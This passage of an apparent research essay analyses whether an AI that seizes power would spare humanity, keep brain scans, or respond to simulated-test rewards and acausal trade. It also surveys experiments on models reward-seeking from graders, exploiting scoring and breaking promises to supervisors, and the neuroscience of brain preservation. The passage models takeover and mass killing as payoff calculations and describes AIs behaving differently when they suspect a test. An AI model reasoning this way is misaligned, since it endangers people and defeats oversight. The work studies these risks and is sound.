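The host might also be indifferent to humans. Bostrom considers the possibility that its members are mostly AIs whose makers failed to align them. If such failures generally led to the same goal, the host might welcome another AI with that goal and not object to how it came to power. He suspects that the host would usually care less about a new AI's goals than about how cooperative it was. Whether killing one's makers and saving their scans counts as cooperative would then depend on the host's norms, which we don't know.

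*What can we say about the cosmic host* questions whether cosmic norms exist. Bostrom's argument requires advanced civilizations to be rational in some recognizable sense, able to coordinate, and stable in their preferences about the universe. It also requires that an AI be able to discover those preferences. Norms that arise without contact depend most on the civilizations being similar, since very different ones may be unable to predict one another. The post also describes early tests in which language models kept returning to a human-centred outlook, even when given instructions meant to shift it. An AI built from such a model might guess that distant civilizations care about human lives only because the people who wrote its training data cared about them.

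### Testers

Simulators have the least use for a record, because they already have every simulated brain and learn only how the AI behaves. Matolcsi would prefer to fill his test with unconscious imitations or actors. If he could, no one would really die when the AI attacked them, but the AI would still fail, because the reward depends on its conduct rather than on lives saved.

Bostrom gives an example that fits this attitude, in which parents hope their child will take over the family farm and could legally inject the child with a serum that guaranteed it. They might refuse out of respect for the child's autonomy, while still hoping the child chooses the farm. Operators who could protect the simulated humans might similarly hold back, to see what the AI does when nobody appears to be stopping it. Bostrom adds that simulators might well be able to continue the lives of those who died in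 the simulation. If so, the AI could not excuse itself by saying that its archive was humanity's only chance of revival.

Matolcsi's operators stop an AI that harms people, but his list of rewards includes two planets for one that "finds it necessary" to kill everyone physically and then runs their uploads. Both can hold if the operators accept that the killing was necessary and let the AI carry on. If they don't, they will stop it partway through the scanning, and Matolcsi offers nothing for scans that were made but not run. An AI that hoped for the two planets would have to guess how strict the operators were.

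The operators would have no reason to object to scanning itself. An AI with a harmless scanner could record everyone who agreed to it, leave them all alive and still pass the test. If it didn't know whether it would face a tester or an alien collector, it could satisfy both this way, and the archive would take almost no resources beyond those it gave up by sparing people. Its choice is therefore between keeping only an archive and keeping both an archive and living people.

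Matolcsi would use a stored copy as part of a reward. Some AIs might let their makers train them into alignment rather than scheme to take over, and he doesn't want his offer to change their minds. If the operators saw a highly capable AI accept this training in a simulation, they would save its code before the training changed its values, revive it outside the simulation and reward it at least as well as an AI that took over and then handed power to an aligned successor. He evidently thinks being stored can be good for an AI, as long as somebody has promised to run it again.

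Matolcsi concedes that there could be so many possible simulators, with so many different goals, that successful humans no longer stand out among them. The AI might then ignore all of them or obey whichever seemed most likely. He doubts that many of the alternatives would be as likely as a successful humanity. Unaligned AIs might also simulate young AIs, but he thinks a civilization friendly to humans has at least as much reason to.

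### When living people earn the AI more

An AI choosing between leaving people alive and keeping only a record of them has to compare what each option would earn it in a test with what it would lose in the real world. Let *p* be the chance that the kind of simulators Matolcsi describes are testing it. Let P_L and P_R be the payments for leaving people alive and for keeping only a record, and let C_L and C_R be what the AI gives up in each case if its world is real. Resources it gives up inside a simulation don't count, because it could never have kept them.

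Leaving people alive has an expected value of *p* × P_L − (1 − *p*) × C_L. Keeping a record has an expected value of *p* × P_R − (1 − *p*) × C_R. The AI should therefore leave people alive when

p(P_L − P_R) > (1 − p)(C_L − C_R).

Matolcsi compared sparing people with destroying them, and his argument can be extended by adding a third option, keeping only a record of them. Suppose the AI receives his payments of ten planets for sparing people and two for keeping only the record, and loses one planet if people live and almost nothing if they don't. It should then leave people alive if 8*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* is greater than 1/9, or about 11 percent.

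The operators would give the AI the two planets for running uploads. If the AI only stored the scans and the operators gave it nothing for them, it would spare people whenever *p* was above 1/11, just as if no record were possible. When *p* is between 1/11 and 1/9 (about 9 to 11 percent), the option of running uploads changes the AI's choice, because sparing people would be better for it than destroying them, but killing them and running their uploads would be better still.

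The threshold rises if the takeover has already killed many people, because Matolcsi would then pay less for the survivors. If half of humanity has died, sparing the others earns the AI five planets. Assuming it could still earn two by running uploads of them, it should spare them only if *p* is above 1/4. Once 80 percent have died, the payment for the survivors is two planets, the same as for uploads. If the AI had to give up any more to keep them physically alive than to upload them, it would then do better to upload them, even if it were certain that it was in a test. Matolcsi presumably didn't intend this, since he wants people to stay physically alive, and he could correct it by paying less for uploads.

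Delay makes a much greater difference. Suppose that sparing people would delay the AI by a year and lose it three galaxies, each with 100 billion usable planets. The AI would lose an extra 300 billion planets, but the extra payment would still be eight. It should then spare people only if the chance that its world is real is below about one in 37.5 billion. Even a one-second delay would lose it about 9,500 planets. With fixed prices, then, an AI that minds delay will choose the record unless it can spare people at least as quickly as it can scan them.

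Matolcsi has promised to pay an AI of this kind significantly more than it expects to lose. If the operators paid ten times the loss for living people and still only two planets for uploads, the threshold would return to almost exactly 1/11. If they also raised the payment for uploads to a fifth of that for living people, it would return to 1/9.

| Loss if people live | Payment for living people | Payment for running uploads | Chance of a test above which the AI should spare people |
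|---|---|---|---|
| 1 planet | 10 planets | 2 planets | 1/9 |
| 1 planet, after half have died | 5 planets | 2 planets | 1/4 |
| 3 galaxies | 10 planets | 2 planets | all but 1 in 37.5 billion |
| 3 galaxies | 6 galaxies | 2 planets | 1/3 |
| 3 galaxies | 30 galaxies | 2 planets | 1/11 |
| 3 galaxies | 30 galaxies | 6 galaxies | 1/9 |

Larger payments also mean that the operators can run fewer tests. If successful humans set aside one part in ten million of 15 billion galaxies, or 1,500 galaxies, they could reward 15 trillion AIs with ten planets each, but only 50 with 30 galaxies each. At 30 galaxies each, if one civilization in 100 succeeds, there are 50 simulated takeovers for every 99 real ones, and *p* is about 34 percent, well above the threshold of 1/11. If only one in 1,000 succeeds, *p* falls to about 5 percent and the AI should choose the record.

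Dividing the same galaxies among more tests would not help. Giving each AI six galaxies instead of 30 would allow 250 tests and raise *p* to 20 percent, but it would also raise the threshold to 1/3. In a comment on his post, Matolcsi accepted the general point that an AI maximizing its expected returns would treat a million tests with a reward of ten planets each the same as one test with a reward of ten million.

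An AI with limited aims is easier to persuade. If it wants only to survive, it loses nothing by giving up a few galaxies, while sparing people raises its chance of surviving one of Matolcsi's tests by at least 25 percentage points. If people posed no danger, any chance of being in a test would be reason enough to spare them. If living humans had a 1 percent chance of building a rival that destroyed the AI, it should spare them when 0.25*p* is greater than 0.01(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that it is in a test, or when *p* is above about 4 percent.

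Simulators who want something else would change the calculation. Suppose the AI gives a 15 percent chance to Matolcsi's simulators and a 5 percent chance to simulators who would give it eight planets more for keeping a record than for sparing living people. Sparing people then gains the AI an average of 0.15 × 8 − 0.05 × 8, or 0.8 planets, in the tests. But there is an 80 percent chance that the AI is not in a test and loses one planet by sparing people, so the two options are equal. Without the rival simulators, a 15 percent chance of Matolcsi's would have been enough to favor sparing people.

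In a sale to aliens, the AI gives up resources and receives its payment in the same world. If it is sure of meeting a buyer, it should keep people alive when the extra payment for living people exceeds the value of the extra resources they need, or P_L − P_R > C_L − C_R. If it has only a chance *m* of meeting one, the condition is *m*(P_L − P_R) > C_L − C_R, because the people have to be fed whether or not a buyer appears. In the example where the archive would sell for 500 units, a buyer who was sure to appear had to offer more than 1,499 for a living population, and one with a 50 percent chance of appearing must offer more than 2,498. These prices are for people the AI never killed. If the buyer would be just as happy with people grown from the archive, P_L barely exceeds P_R, and the AI has no reason to keep the originals.

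In a trade with a distant civilization, the AI certainly gives up the resources, and the payment arrives in a branch that may have more or less measure than its own. If *w* is the measure of the payer's branch divided by the measure of the AI's, the AI should keep people alive when *w*(P_L − P_R) > C_L − C_R. With Matolcsi's prices and a loss of one planet, *w* must be greater than 1/8. This is equivalent to the simulation result, since a probability of 1/9 means odds of 1 to 8, and it agrees with his view that his scheme is essentially acausal trade.

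Generosity lowers this threshold even if the payer still values uploads a fifth as much as living people. If evidential cooperation multiplied both prices by 1.5, the low end of Finnveden's range, the payer would give 15 planets for living people and three for uploads, and *w* would need to exceed 1/12. At the high end, the prices would be 100 planets and 20, and *w* would need to exceed 1/80. The threshold falls because the AI weighs the difference between the prices against a fixed loss of one planet, and that difference grows with the payer's concern for humans.

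## Whether and when an AI would act on these motives

An AI would have to decide what to do with humans during its takeover or soon afterwards, when it would give up the most by sparing them and might not yet be able to predict distant civilizations well. Greenblatt raised this problem in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. An acausal bargain depends on such predictions. If a distant civilization knows that its offer can't affect what an AI does at this stage, it has no reason to make one, and an AI that realizes this has no reason to spare anyone.

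Greenblatt thought that a binding promise might avoid the difficulty if humanity specified it well. A young AI could presumably read such a promise instead of inferring it. But he added that aliens or people in other branches would have to make similar promises for anyone here to be saved, and the AI can't read those.

### Putting off the decision

The AI could put off some of its sacrifices. Shlegeris pointed out that the sunlight an AI would lose by leaving the Earth alone, a loss people often mention, wouldn't matter to it until late in its expansion. Another commenter suggested that it could move everyone to a space station weighing a trillion tons, use the Earth for industry, and terraform a new planet for them a few thousand years later. The station would have a mass of about 120 tons per person, and the AI would have those few thousand years to decide whether anyone was likely to reward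 it for providing the planet.

Other sacrifices can't be postponed. Habryka thought that much of what the AI would give up by leaving people alive was safety, because each year it held back from using the Earth to expand would be another year in which somebody could build a hostile AI or an asteroid could destroy it. Greenblatt adds, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, that an AI without complete control might hold on to power more reliably if it killed most people, or might spare people because it needed human allies for a while. In either case, a promise of ten planets would make little difference to its decision.

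If the AI could already scan brains, it could kill everyone, keep the scans, and still have something to offer an alien collector or a distant civilization that only wanted these people to live again at some point. But it would lose any reward for preventing the killing.

Simulation hedging is the hardest of these motives to postpone. Suppose an AI that reasons causally thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it is in one of Matolcsi's tests when it takes over, and a 1 percent chance once it has settled a thousand stars. If passing the test earns it ten planets for each one it gives up, it should spare people while the chance is above 1/11, so it would spare them at first and kill them later. Matolcsi's operators therefore want a permanent commitment at the start. They also forbid the AI to investigate before committing, so Shlegeris's idea of sparing people until the AI could run powerful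 simulations would probably fail the test, even though nobody had died.

A causal AI could still have good reason to bind itself early. While it thinks it is as likely as not to be in a test, a binding commitment has an expected gain of five planets and an expected loss of half a planet. It knows it will later want to break the commitment, so it has to make that impossible before then. An updateless AI wouldn't need to bind itself, because it would keep following the policy that looked best at the beginning.

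### What kind of AI would respond

Matolcsi thought others in the discussion were too confident that the first AI to take over would be updateless. He saw a decent chance that it would follow something closer to causal decision theory, which he considered very common among humans. Habryka disagreed, citing how people naturally respond to threats. They often refuse to give in even when giving in would leave them better off, which is hard to explain if they consider only what each act will cause.

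Evidential decision theory falls between the two. It tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, whether or not the act causes the outcome. An evidential AI could treat its own decision to spare people as a sign that a distant civilization had predicted that decision and was making paperclips for it. Greenblatt thought that if an evidential or updateless AI valued resources roughly in proportion to their quantity, the people offering the reward wouldn't need to simulate it, but only to predict accurately what it would do.

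An evidential AI, though, has reason to make this trade only if the other civilization exists. If there is only one world and humans lost in it, no other civilization is making paperclips for the AI, and sparing people isn't evidence of anything it wants. An updateless AI might spare them even if there is only one world. Before it knew who would win, it would have gained from a bargain in which the winner did something for the loser, and it might keep its side after winning. One commenter thought the trade should work on these terms, without simulations or other branches.

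Two other commenters disagreed about whether it is reasonable to be updateless. One cared only about the real world and thought it would be a mistake to act as though imaginary ones mattered. The other was puzzled about why, if there is only one real world, a person would ever want her earlier self to overrule her later self, who knows more about it. The first answered with a well-known case in which a driver finds a woman stranded in the desert and will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him when they reach a cash machine. She wants to be someone who pays while she is in the desert, but once she reaches the cash machine she would be better off keeping the money. An AI that has already won is in the same position as the woman at the cash machine, because it has nothing more to gain by keeping its side of the bargain.

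The second commenter no longer fully endorsed updateless decision theory either, but still preferred it to any other specific theory. The commenter thought that an AI built to use the theory would keep using it until it decided not to, which might be never. Whether an AI acted on these motives could therefore depend largely on how it happened to reason when it came to power.

#### Counting simulations

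An AI that cares about the world outside its own senses will judge these offers differently from one that cares only about its experiences. Soares described humans who survive in one branch in a billion and run a trillion convincing simulations there. If every copy counts equally, an AI that seems to have conquered the Earth should give odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is simulated. Soares thought these odds would not matter to an AI that wants to fill as much of reality as possible with tiny spirals, because it would compare policies only by how much matter each gets it.

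Suppose the survivors give the AI ten planets in each simulation, or ten trillion altogether. A billionth of that is 10,000 planets, while sparing people in a real takeover loses the AI only one. This AI cares about the total number of planets, not the number of simulations. But an AI that wants only a long life or a high score for itself would have little reason to consider a single simulation in a billionth of reality, while odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is in a simulation might decide what it does.

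Matolcsi wanted to run many simulations because some AIs may not reason like ideal traders. He expected the simulations to take few resources compared with the rewards, so dividing the same rewards among more simulations would lose almost nothing. He also suggested making some simulated societies more disorganized than ours, so that an AI with incompetent makers would suspect that more competent humans existed elsewhere. Some simulated universes could be smaller than the real one, so that the AI would imagine something bigger outside. The operators might even tamper with a simulated AI's reasoning to make it think that humans had almost no chance of solving alignment. An AI that reached the same conclusion in the real world then couldn't be sure it was right. Matolcsi had moral doubts about this last idea. One reply was that such tricks matter only if the AI reasons causally or is bad at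 decision theory.

#### Seekers of reward

An AI that wants reward for its own sake may be the easiest to influence. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that AIs seeking reward, deployment or similar kinds of success can often be satisfied with so few resources that other AIs, or people trying to seize power, could easily win them over. They might even respond to remote incentives from someone who has never had access to the company developing them. Simulators, as a very remote example, could promise such an AI a high score that lasted for ever while giving up almost nothing, but a criminal with a computer could make the same promise.

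#### AIs that ignore the offer

Some AIs might not act on these motives at all. Matolcsi imagined one that hears the argument about simulators and dismisses it in favor of the planet in front of it. He doubted that an AI with so little patience for abstract argument could manage a complicated takeover. But he also knew that some shrewd politicians would never take the simulation hypothesis seriously, and he didn't know what kind of mind the AI would have. Greenblatt worried that an AI might be bad at carrying out tiny priorities unrelated to the rest of its work, as human organizations nearly always are. He thought an AI that was building industry on a vast scale might be better placed to carry them out.

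Matolcsi insists that the simulations' operators must never create a mind that won't eventually be glad to have existed. An AI that suffered constantly, and could never be satisfied until the whole universe was paperclips, might therefore conclude that decent people would not have simulated it. It would then think its world was real and feel free to kill everyone. Matolcsi considers this unlikely and would rather accept the risk than create suffering minds to prevent it.

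### Offers, threats and scams

An AI that would give up a planet because of an argument about invisible simulators might give up everything else because of similar arguments. A commenter under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* thought that such an AI would never take over the world, because others would learn to exploit it and it would be destroyed at once. Greenblatt agreed that a causal AI that took simulations seriously might lose all its property this way. Humans would be competing with everyone else who could run a simulation, and would have to offer more and more for each extra concession, until asking for more was hardly worthwhile. He thought humans would do better to trade with whoever ended up with the AI's resources.

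Matolcsi hoped that the AI would give humans their planet before it made deals with other simulators, since successful descendants of humanity might be the first simulators it thought of. Any foolish deals it made later wouldn't matter to the people on Earth. This depends on the AI committing itself before it has thought of many alternatives, and another commenter described one it might find quickly. If, in the Triassic, there was a 20 percent chance that relatives of the crocodile would eventually build a friendly superintelligence and only a 0.01 percent chance that humans would, crocodile civilizations would hold 2,000 times as many branches as human ones. An AI that wanted to please the simulators with the most resources might then try to work out what those civilizations wanted.

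The same commenter thought that people who believed they could already bargain with their simulators should immediately stop being cruel to crows, in case some of the simulators were descended from crows. Matolcsi saw less reason to worry about crows. He argued that some of the people running his tests would remember being afraid that an AI would kill their families, while no crow 50 million years ago was fighting primates for control of the planet and wishing for a way to make them merciful if they won.

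Greenblatt argued that Matolcsi's proposal was not a scam, because an AI that accepted it would have more resources on average than one that refused. A critic compared it to a bet on a coin toss offered by someone who has already seen the result. Accepting such a bet would be foolish at any odds, because the other person can choose to offer it only when you are going to lose. The comparison is imperfect, because Matolcsi's humans make their offer before they know whether they will succeed, and they can't withdraw it if they fail.

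But they could break their word if they succeed, and nothing they do now can bind their descendants. A commenter thought a young AI would see about a 50 percent chance that they keep it, and would accept anyway. In the earlier example, where one civilization succeeds for every 99 that fail, and runs 1,000 simulations, those odds reduce the average number of simulations to 500. About 83 percent of the AIs that appear to have conquered the Earth would still be in tests.

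Soares objected instead that the plan would be a threat against an AI that cares about its experiences in proportion to how many copies have them, and he expected sane reasoners to ignore such threats. An agent known to give in invites more threats, so it may do better to be known for never giving in. Habryka thought that fooling young superintelligences would probably also provoke retaliation from mature ones.

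Matolcsi replied that he wasn't trying to fool or threaten anyone. He wanted every AI he created to be better off for having existed, partly for moral reasons and partly so that nobody could classify his offer as a threat.

One way to tell an offer from a threat is to ask whether the AI would have been better off if the other party had left it alone. A paperclip maximizer loses nothing when someone in another branch builds simulations, and it may gain some planets, so Matolcsi's proposal is an offer to it. Rolf Nelson's 2007 promise looks more like a threat. Without the copies, his rogue AI could take the Earth and be almost certain of finishing its calculation, and the promise works by making it less certain. Matolcsi's treatment of AIs that want only to survive is harder to classify. Simulations give such an AI at least some chance of living on, but they also mean that an AI that has conquered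 the Earth has to worry that it is in one and could be switched off.

### Language models and Newcomb's problem

Researchers have begun to test how existing language models reason about predictors and copies of themselves. Most of these tests use Newcomb's problem in its usual form, in which the player can't see whether the closed box holds the million dollars. In December 2024, Oesterheld and several co-authors found that models that scored higher on general tests and on decision theory questions were more likely to take only the closed box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a forum post from early 2026, describes that result and reports an informal check of seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box. In a 2020 survey, about 39 percent of philosophers chose to take both.

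The post then reduced the million dollars to $1,001. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, taking one box now yields about $991 on average, and taking both yields about $1,010. Taking one box pays better only if the predictor is more than 99.95 percent accurate. DeepSeek and Kimi changed their answers. Grok did the same calculation as DeepSeek but still took one box.

The models also considered a case in which smoking is harmless, but a gene both causes cancer and makes people want to smoke. A simple evidential reasoner avoids smoking, because smoking would be evidence that she has the gene. The models that answered all chose to smoke. This suggests something closer to functional decision theory, which is related to updateless decision theory and also takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The evidence is weak, because the models were asked for "personal" answers, two of them were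 used through an account that might have stored preferences, and the questions weren't repeated systematically.

The word "thirder" in the title refers to a puzzle about a woman whom experimenters wake once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. A thirder says that when she wakes, she should put the chance of heads at one third, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads. All seven models agreed with the thirder answer. An AI that reasoned this way would take the possibility that it is simulated very seriously. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone runs 1,000 simulations of AIs like itself for every real one, and a 50 percent chance that no one runs any. A thirder AI would conclude that it is 99.8 percent likely to be simulated, while an AI that gave heads a half would put the chance at about 50 percent.

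The models that chose one box in Newcomb's problem did so while the box was closed. An agent that follows evidential decision theory makes the same choice, but takes both boxes when it can see the million. A model that takes only the closed box might therefore still kill everyone once it knew that it had won.

Models now know a great deal about these puzzles. DTBench tests them on situations in which someone accurately predicts a model's behaviour or the model meets near copies of itself. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of the test's questions correctly. Random guessing would score 40 percent on these 407 questions, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Another 130 questions ask which theory a model favours and have no agreed answers. A model that is excellent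 at working out what an updateless agent would do may not act that way itself.

#### Cooperating with similar players

Models' choices in a game may be better evidence than their statements about one. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 percent. They collected ten answers from each model at each level of similarity. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o refused to cooperate essentially every time.

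When given a similarity score, six models never cooperated at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated, even at 100 percent. It tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, as causal decision theory recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity, but never above 90 percent. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at all similarity levels.

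The models that cooperated seemed to do so mostly because they thought it would raise their own scores, not out of kindness, and acausal trade depends on this kind of self-interest. When Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the reasons given, concern for the player's own score was prominent in every case and concern for the total was mostly absent.

To describe this reasoning, the researchers used a number *b*, the probability that the other player would change her choice in the same way if the first player changed hers. In the twins' game from earlier, a twin who expects both to send the money gets $1,000. If she takes the $100 instead, she ends up with $100 if her sister does the same and $1,100 if not. She should therefore send the money when

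1,000 ≥ 100*b* + 1,100(1 − *b*),

which means that *b* must be at least 10 percent. The researchers' definition covers only games in which both players are in the same position, but similar arithmetic applies to an AI deciding whether to spare the Earth for ten planets in a branch of equal measure. By refusing, it would keep one planet and lose ten with probability *b*, so it should accept if *b* is more than 10 percent.

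The experiment also gives some evidence that such AIs would be easy to deceive. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the researchers told them that a score existed but was unavailable. When models judged similarity themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated it as very similar to their own. An AI that made this mistake about a distant civilization might spare people for a reward that nobody was offering. Cooperation also became much harder with more than two players, and an AI would have to consider many parties that might reward it.

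Later training could change these habits. Suppose developers had copies of a model play the twins' game against one another and rewarded the copies that did better than average. Whatever the others did, a copy that took the money would finish $100 ahead of one that sent it. The training would therefore favour taking the money, although a group that always sent it would be much richer than one that always took it.

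### Playing to the grader

Simulators who reward good behaviour resemble the graders that score a model's answers during training, and there is better evidence that models respond to graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI was still training. Someone asked it for a random odd number, but the request also contained what looked like a stray block of data showing that a grader would reward even numbers. The model answered 4 to satisfy the grader.

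To measure this tendency, researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders preferred one style of computer code and that users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional European law favoured another. The second copy read the reverse. If the copy told that graders prefer a certain style uses it 90 percent of the time, and the copy told that they prefer the other style uses it 20 percent of the time, the gap is 70 percentage points towards the graders' preference.

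They applied this to several stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, from a run that contained no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between the other authorities stayed near zero. Another model's average gap on one style of code rose from 33 points to 86 after Redwood Research deliberately trained it to exploit flaws in its scoring. Redwood also thinks that newer models behave like this without being trained to, and that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to exploit flaws in their scoring because it raises their score.

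Matolcsi wrote his post mainly to give a future AI evidence that people would reward it for mercy. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues gives this approach some support, since documents about what somebody rewards changed what a model did. But the researchers trained their models on whole collections of documents written for the purpose, while an AI would find Matolcsi's post among a vast number of others, including replies from people who think his plan won't work. Their model also had a long history of earning rewards from graders, whereas no model has a history of simulators rewarding it for mercy.

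In a second, less encouraging part of the experiment, the researchers gave a model a task that it could finish only by using a forbidden tool, after it had promised a supervisor not to use that tool. Late in training, whether the model kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task by any means. A similar test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, had the same result. An AI that thinks it is being tested may therefore become less careful if it believes that the testers want results, so Matolcsi's plan works only if the AI believes that they want mercy.

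Models already notice graders some of the time. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of a sample of training episodes, based on monitoring of its internal activity. Suspecting a grader is much more modest than suspecting that the whole world is a simulation. A model in training does have a grader, and it has often seen the kinds of task that graders set. A superintelligence wondering about simulators would have no similar experience of them, and it might also have rewritten its own goals after training.

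An AI that suspected it was in a simulation could become less kind itself. If it had read about Matolcsi's unconscious imitations of people, it might doubt that anyone around it could suffer. An AI that would have spared humans because it cared about them a little would then have less reason to, and their lives would depend more on its guess about what the simulators wanted.

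## Whether a stored copy preserves the person

An archive that satisfies an alien buyer may do nothing for the people recorded in it. They benefit only if somebody revives them and treats them well, and even then they may disagree about whether they have survived.

### What a record must contain

A buyer that wanted to know what humans were like could learn a lot from their books, films and genomes. With the right technology, it could also grow new humans from the genomes, which would bring back the species but no one who had lived before. A child grown from a dead woman's genome would be like an identical twin born much later, with none of her memories.

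In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered whether a superintelligence could reconstruct a dead person from whatever remained, such as brain scans, genes, recordings, writings and other people's accounts. Writings might help it recover a little more of the person, but if a woman left only a few letters, it would have to invent most of her memories.

To revive her with her own memories and character, it would need a detailed record of her brain. It probably wouldn't need a record of the brain's electrical activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until this activity stops, and the patients wake with their long-term memories and personalities largely intact. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, cites this as evidence that the brain's structure holds this information. Short-term memory probably depends on electrical activity, so someone revived from a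 scan might not remember her last few minutes.

It is less clear which parts of the structure hold memories. In *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention*, researchers put mice into a state like hibernation. Neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, became much less active and lost many of their spines, the tiny outgrowths on which they receive signals, but the mice kept their memories. One group of spines survived, those that shared a terminal with other spines.

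*Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026), an announcement from the Japanese sleep research institute WPI-IIIS, concludes from an experiment on mice that memories last because of how the connections between neurons are arranged. The strength of individual connections seemed to matter less. If the same is true of humans, a scan would have to record the wiring accurately but might not have to measure the strength of every synapse. The mice's brains stayed alive throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that a memory could be read from a dead brain.

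### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists on this question. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in how neurons connect and how strongly, with molecular details playing a smaller part. They disagreed on how detailed a scan would have to be. Most thought it could leave out the arrangement of atoms inside molecules, but most also thought it would sometimes have to record the types and positions of individual molecules. The electron microscope images behind today's brain maps show the shapes of cells but few of their molecules.

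The survey then described a brain preserved under ideal conditions by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue with chemicals and stores it at a very low temperature. The median respondent gave a 41 percent chance that such a brain would hold enough information for someone to decode at least some long-term memories. The answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, so few respondents may hold a view close to the median.

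A buyer who only wanted knowledge could just decode memories, but reviving someone would take a whole brain emulation. The survey defined this as a digital brain that copies the original's inner workings so closely that nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour. The median respondent gave a 40 percent chance that one could in theory be made from an animal's preserved brain and general recordings of brain activity from others of its species. The median rose to 62 percent if scientists had also recorded the activity of that animal's own brain cells. An AI that wanted the best possible record would therefore have a reason to keep people alive at least long enough to study them.

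The median respondent expected the first emulation of a human by about 2125, with a 10 percent chance of one by 2075. A superintelligence might need far less time, but it could not recover information that a scan had failed to capture. The respondents disagreed about whether brain structure alone contains enough information.

The survey has some weaknesses. Only 12 percent of the memory specialists and 7 percent of the other neuroscientists whom the researchers reached took part. The specialists were less hopeful about decoding memories, with a median of 30 percent against 50 percent for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers' affiliations include the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the idea that preservation works.

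Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also warn that brains are seldom preserved so well in practice. Once the blood stops flowing, cells can die and synapses can disappear. An AI that froze people's brains hours after killing them might be storing brains that nobody could ever revive.

The best direct evidence that memories can survive preservation comes from nematode worms that researchers trained, froze and revived, and that still behaved as they had learned to. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, a 2026 paper by a group that includes one of those researchers, notes that nobody has independently repeated the experiment and that the worm has about 300 neurons, while a human has roughly 86 billion. According to the paper, it is unresolved whether preserving the brain's structure is enough to preserve memory, let alone personal identity.

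### How much of a brain anyone has mapped

The largest map of mammalian brain tissue published in 2025 covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain. It contains more than 200,000 cells, about 82,000 of them neurons, and over 500 million synapses, according to Scientific American's *Biggest Brain Map Ever Shows Mouse Neurons in Stunning Detail*. More than 150 neuroscientists worked on it for seven years, and the data take up 1.6 petabytes, as Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero* reports. Software traced the cells through the images, but people had to check its work, and Princeton University (2025) said the checking was not yet finished.

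Before slicing the tissue, the team showed films to the living animal and recorded how its neurons responded. The map therefore combines structure with activity, the combination that raised the survey's estimate from 40 to 62 percent. Scientists have used the project's data to build a "digital twin", a model of the mouse's brain on which they can try out ideas before testing them in the laboratory. Nobody claims that the model has the mouse's memories.

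In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, which they called the largest brain map to date. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, twice as many as the mouse sample, and includes the nerve cord that connects the brain to the body. Researchers took about four years to make it, according to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*.

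A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the fly. It has about a million times as many neurons as the mouse sample, 190,000 times as many synapses and 1.2 million times the volume. At seven years per cubic millimetre, mapping one human brain would take more than 8 million years. *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, a news report on the fly map, describes a human map at this level of detail as far beyond present capacity.

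An AI that had taken over the world would presumably have better microscopes and enough computing power to do without human checkers. The more serious problem is that even a perfect wiring diagram may not be enough to make a brain run. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues mention a computer model, built from an earlier map of a fly's brain, that partly reproduced how flies feed. But feeding is an instinct, and nobody has yet shown that a model built from a map can recall something a particular animal learned.

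### Whether the copy is the same person

Suppose an alien civilization runs a scan of a woman who died 50 million years earlier, and someone wakes up who remembers her life and answers to her name. Philosophers disagree about whether the woman has survived.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a machine that records the exact state of every cell in a traveller's body while destroying it, and another on Mars that builds a replica out of new matter. Parfit argued that what matters in survival is continuity of memory, intention and character, whatever causes it, and that travelling this way is about as good as ordinary survival. On this view, neither the long wait nor the new material makes a difference, provided that the program really has a mind.

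Parfit then supposed that a newer machine leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, so that he has a few days to live and can talk to his replica on Mars. Parfit thought that even dying in this way, with the replica living on, was about as good as surviving. An AI with a harmless scanner could put people in the same position by recording them and killing them a few days later. Many of them would struggle to take comfort in the recording.

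In *The Self and the Future* (1970), Bernard Williams gave a reason to think that a person goes where her body goes. Suppose someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, but will first replace your memories with another person's. Most people would still be afraid, as if they expected to feel the pain themselves. If they are right, a person can lose all her memories and remain herself. Someone with her memories but not her body may then be somebody else, in which case aliens who ran a copy of her memories on a computer after her body was destroyed would not bring her back.

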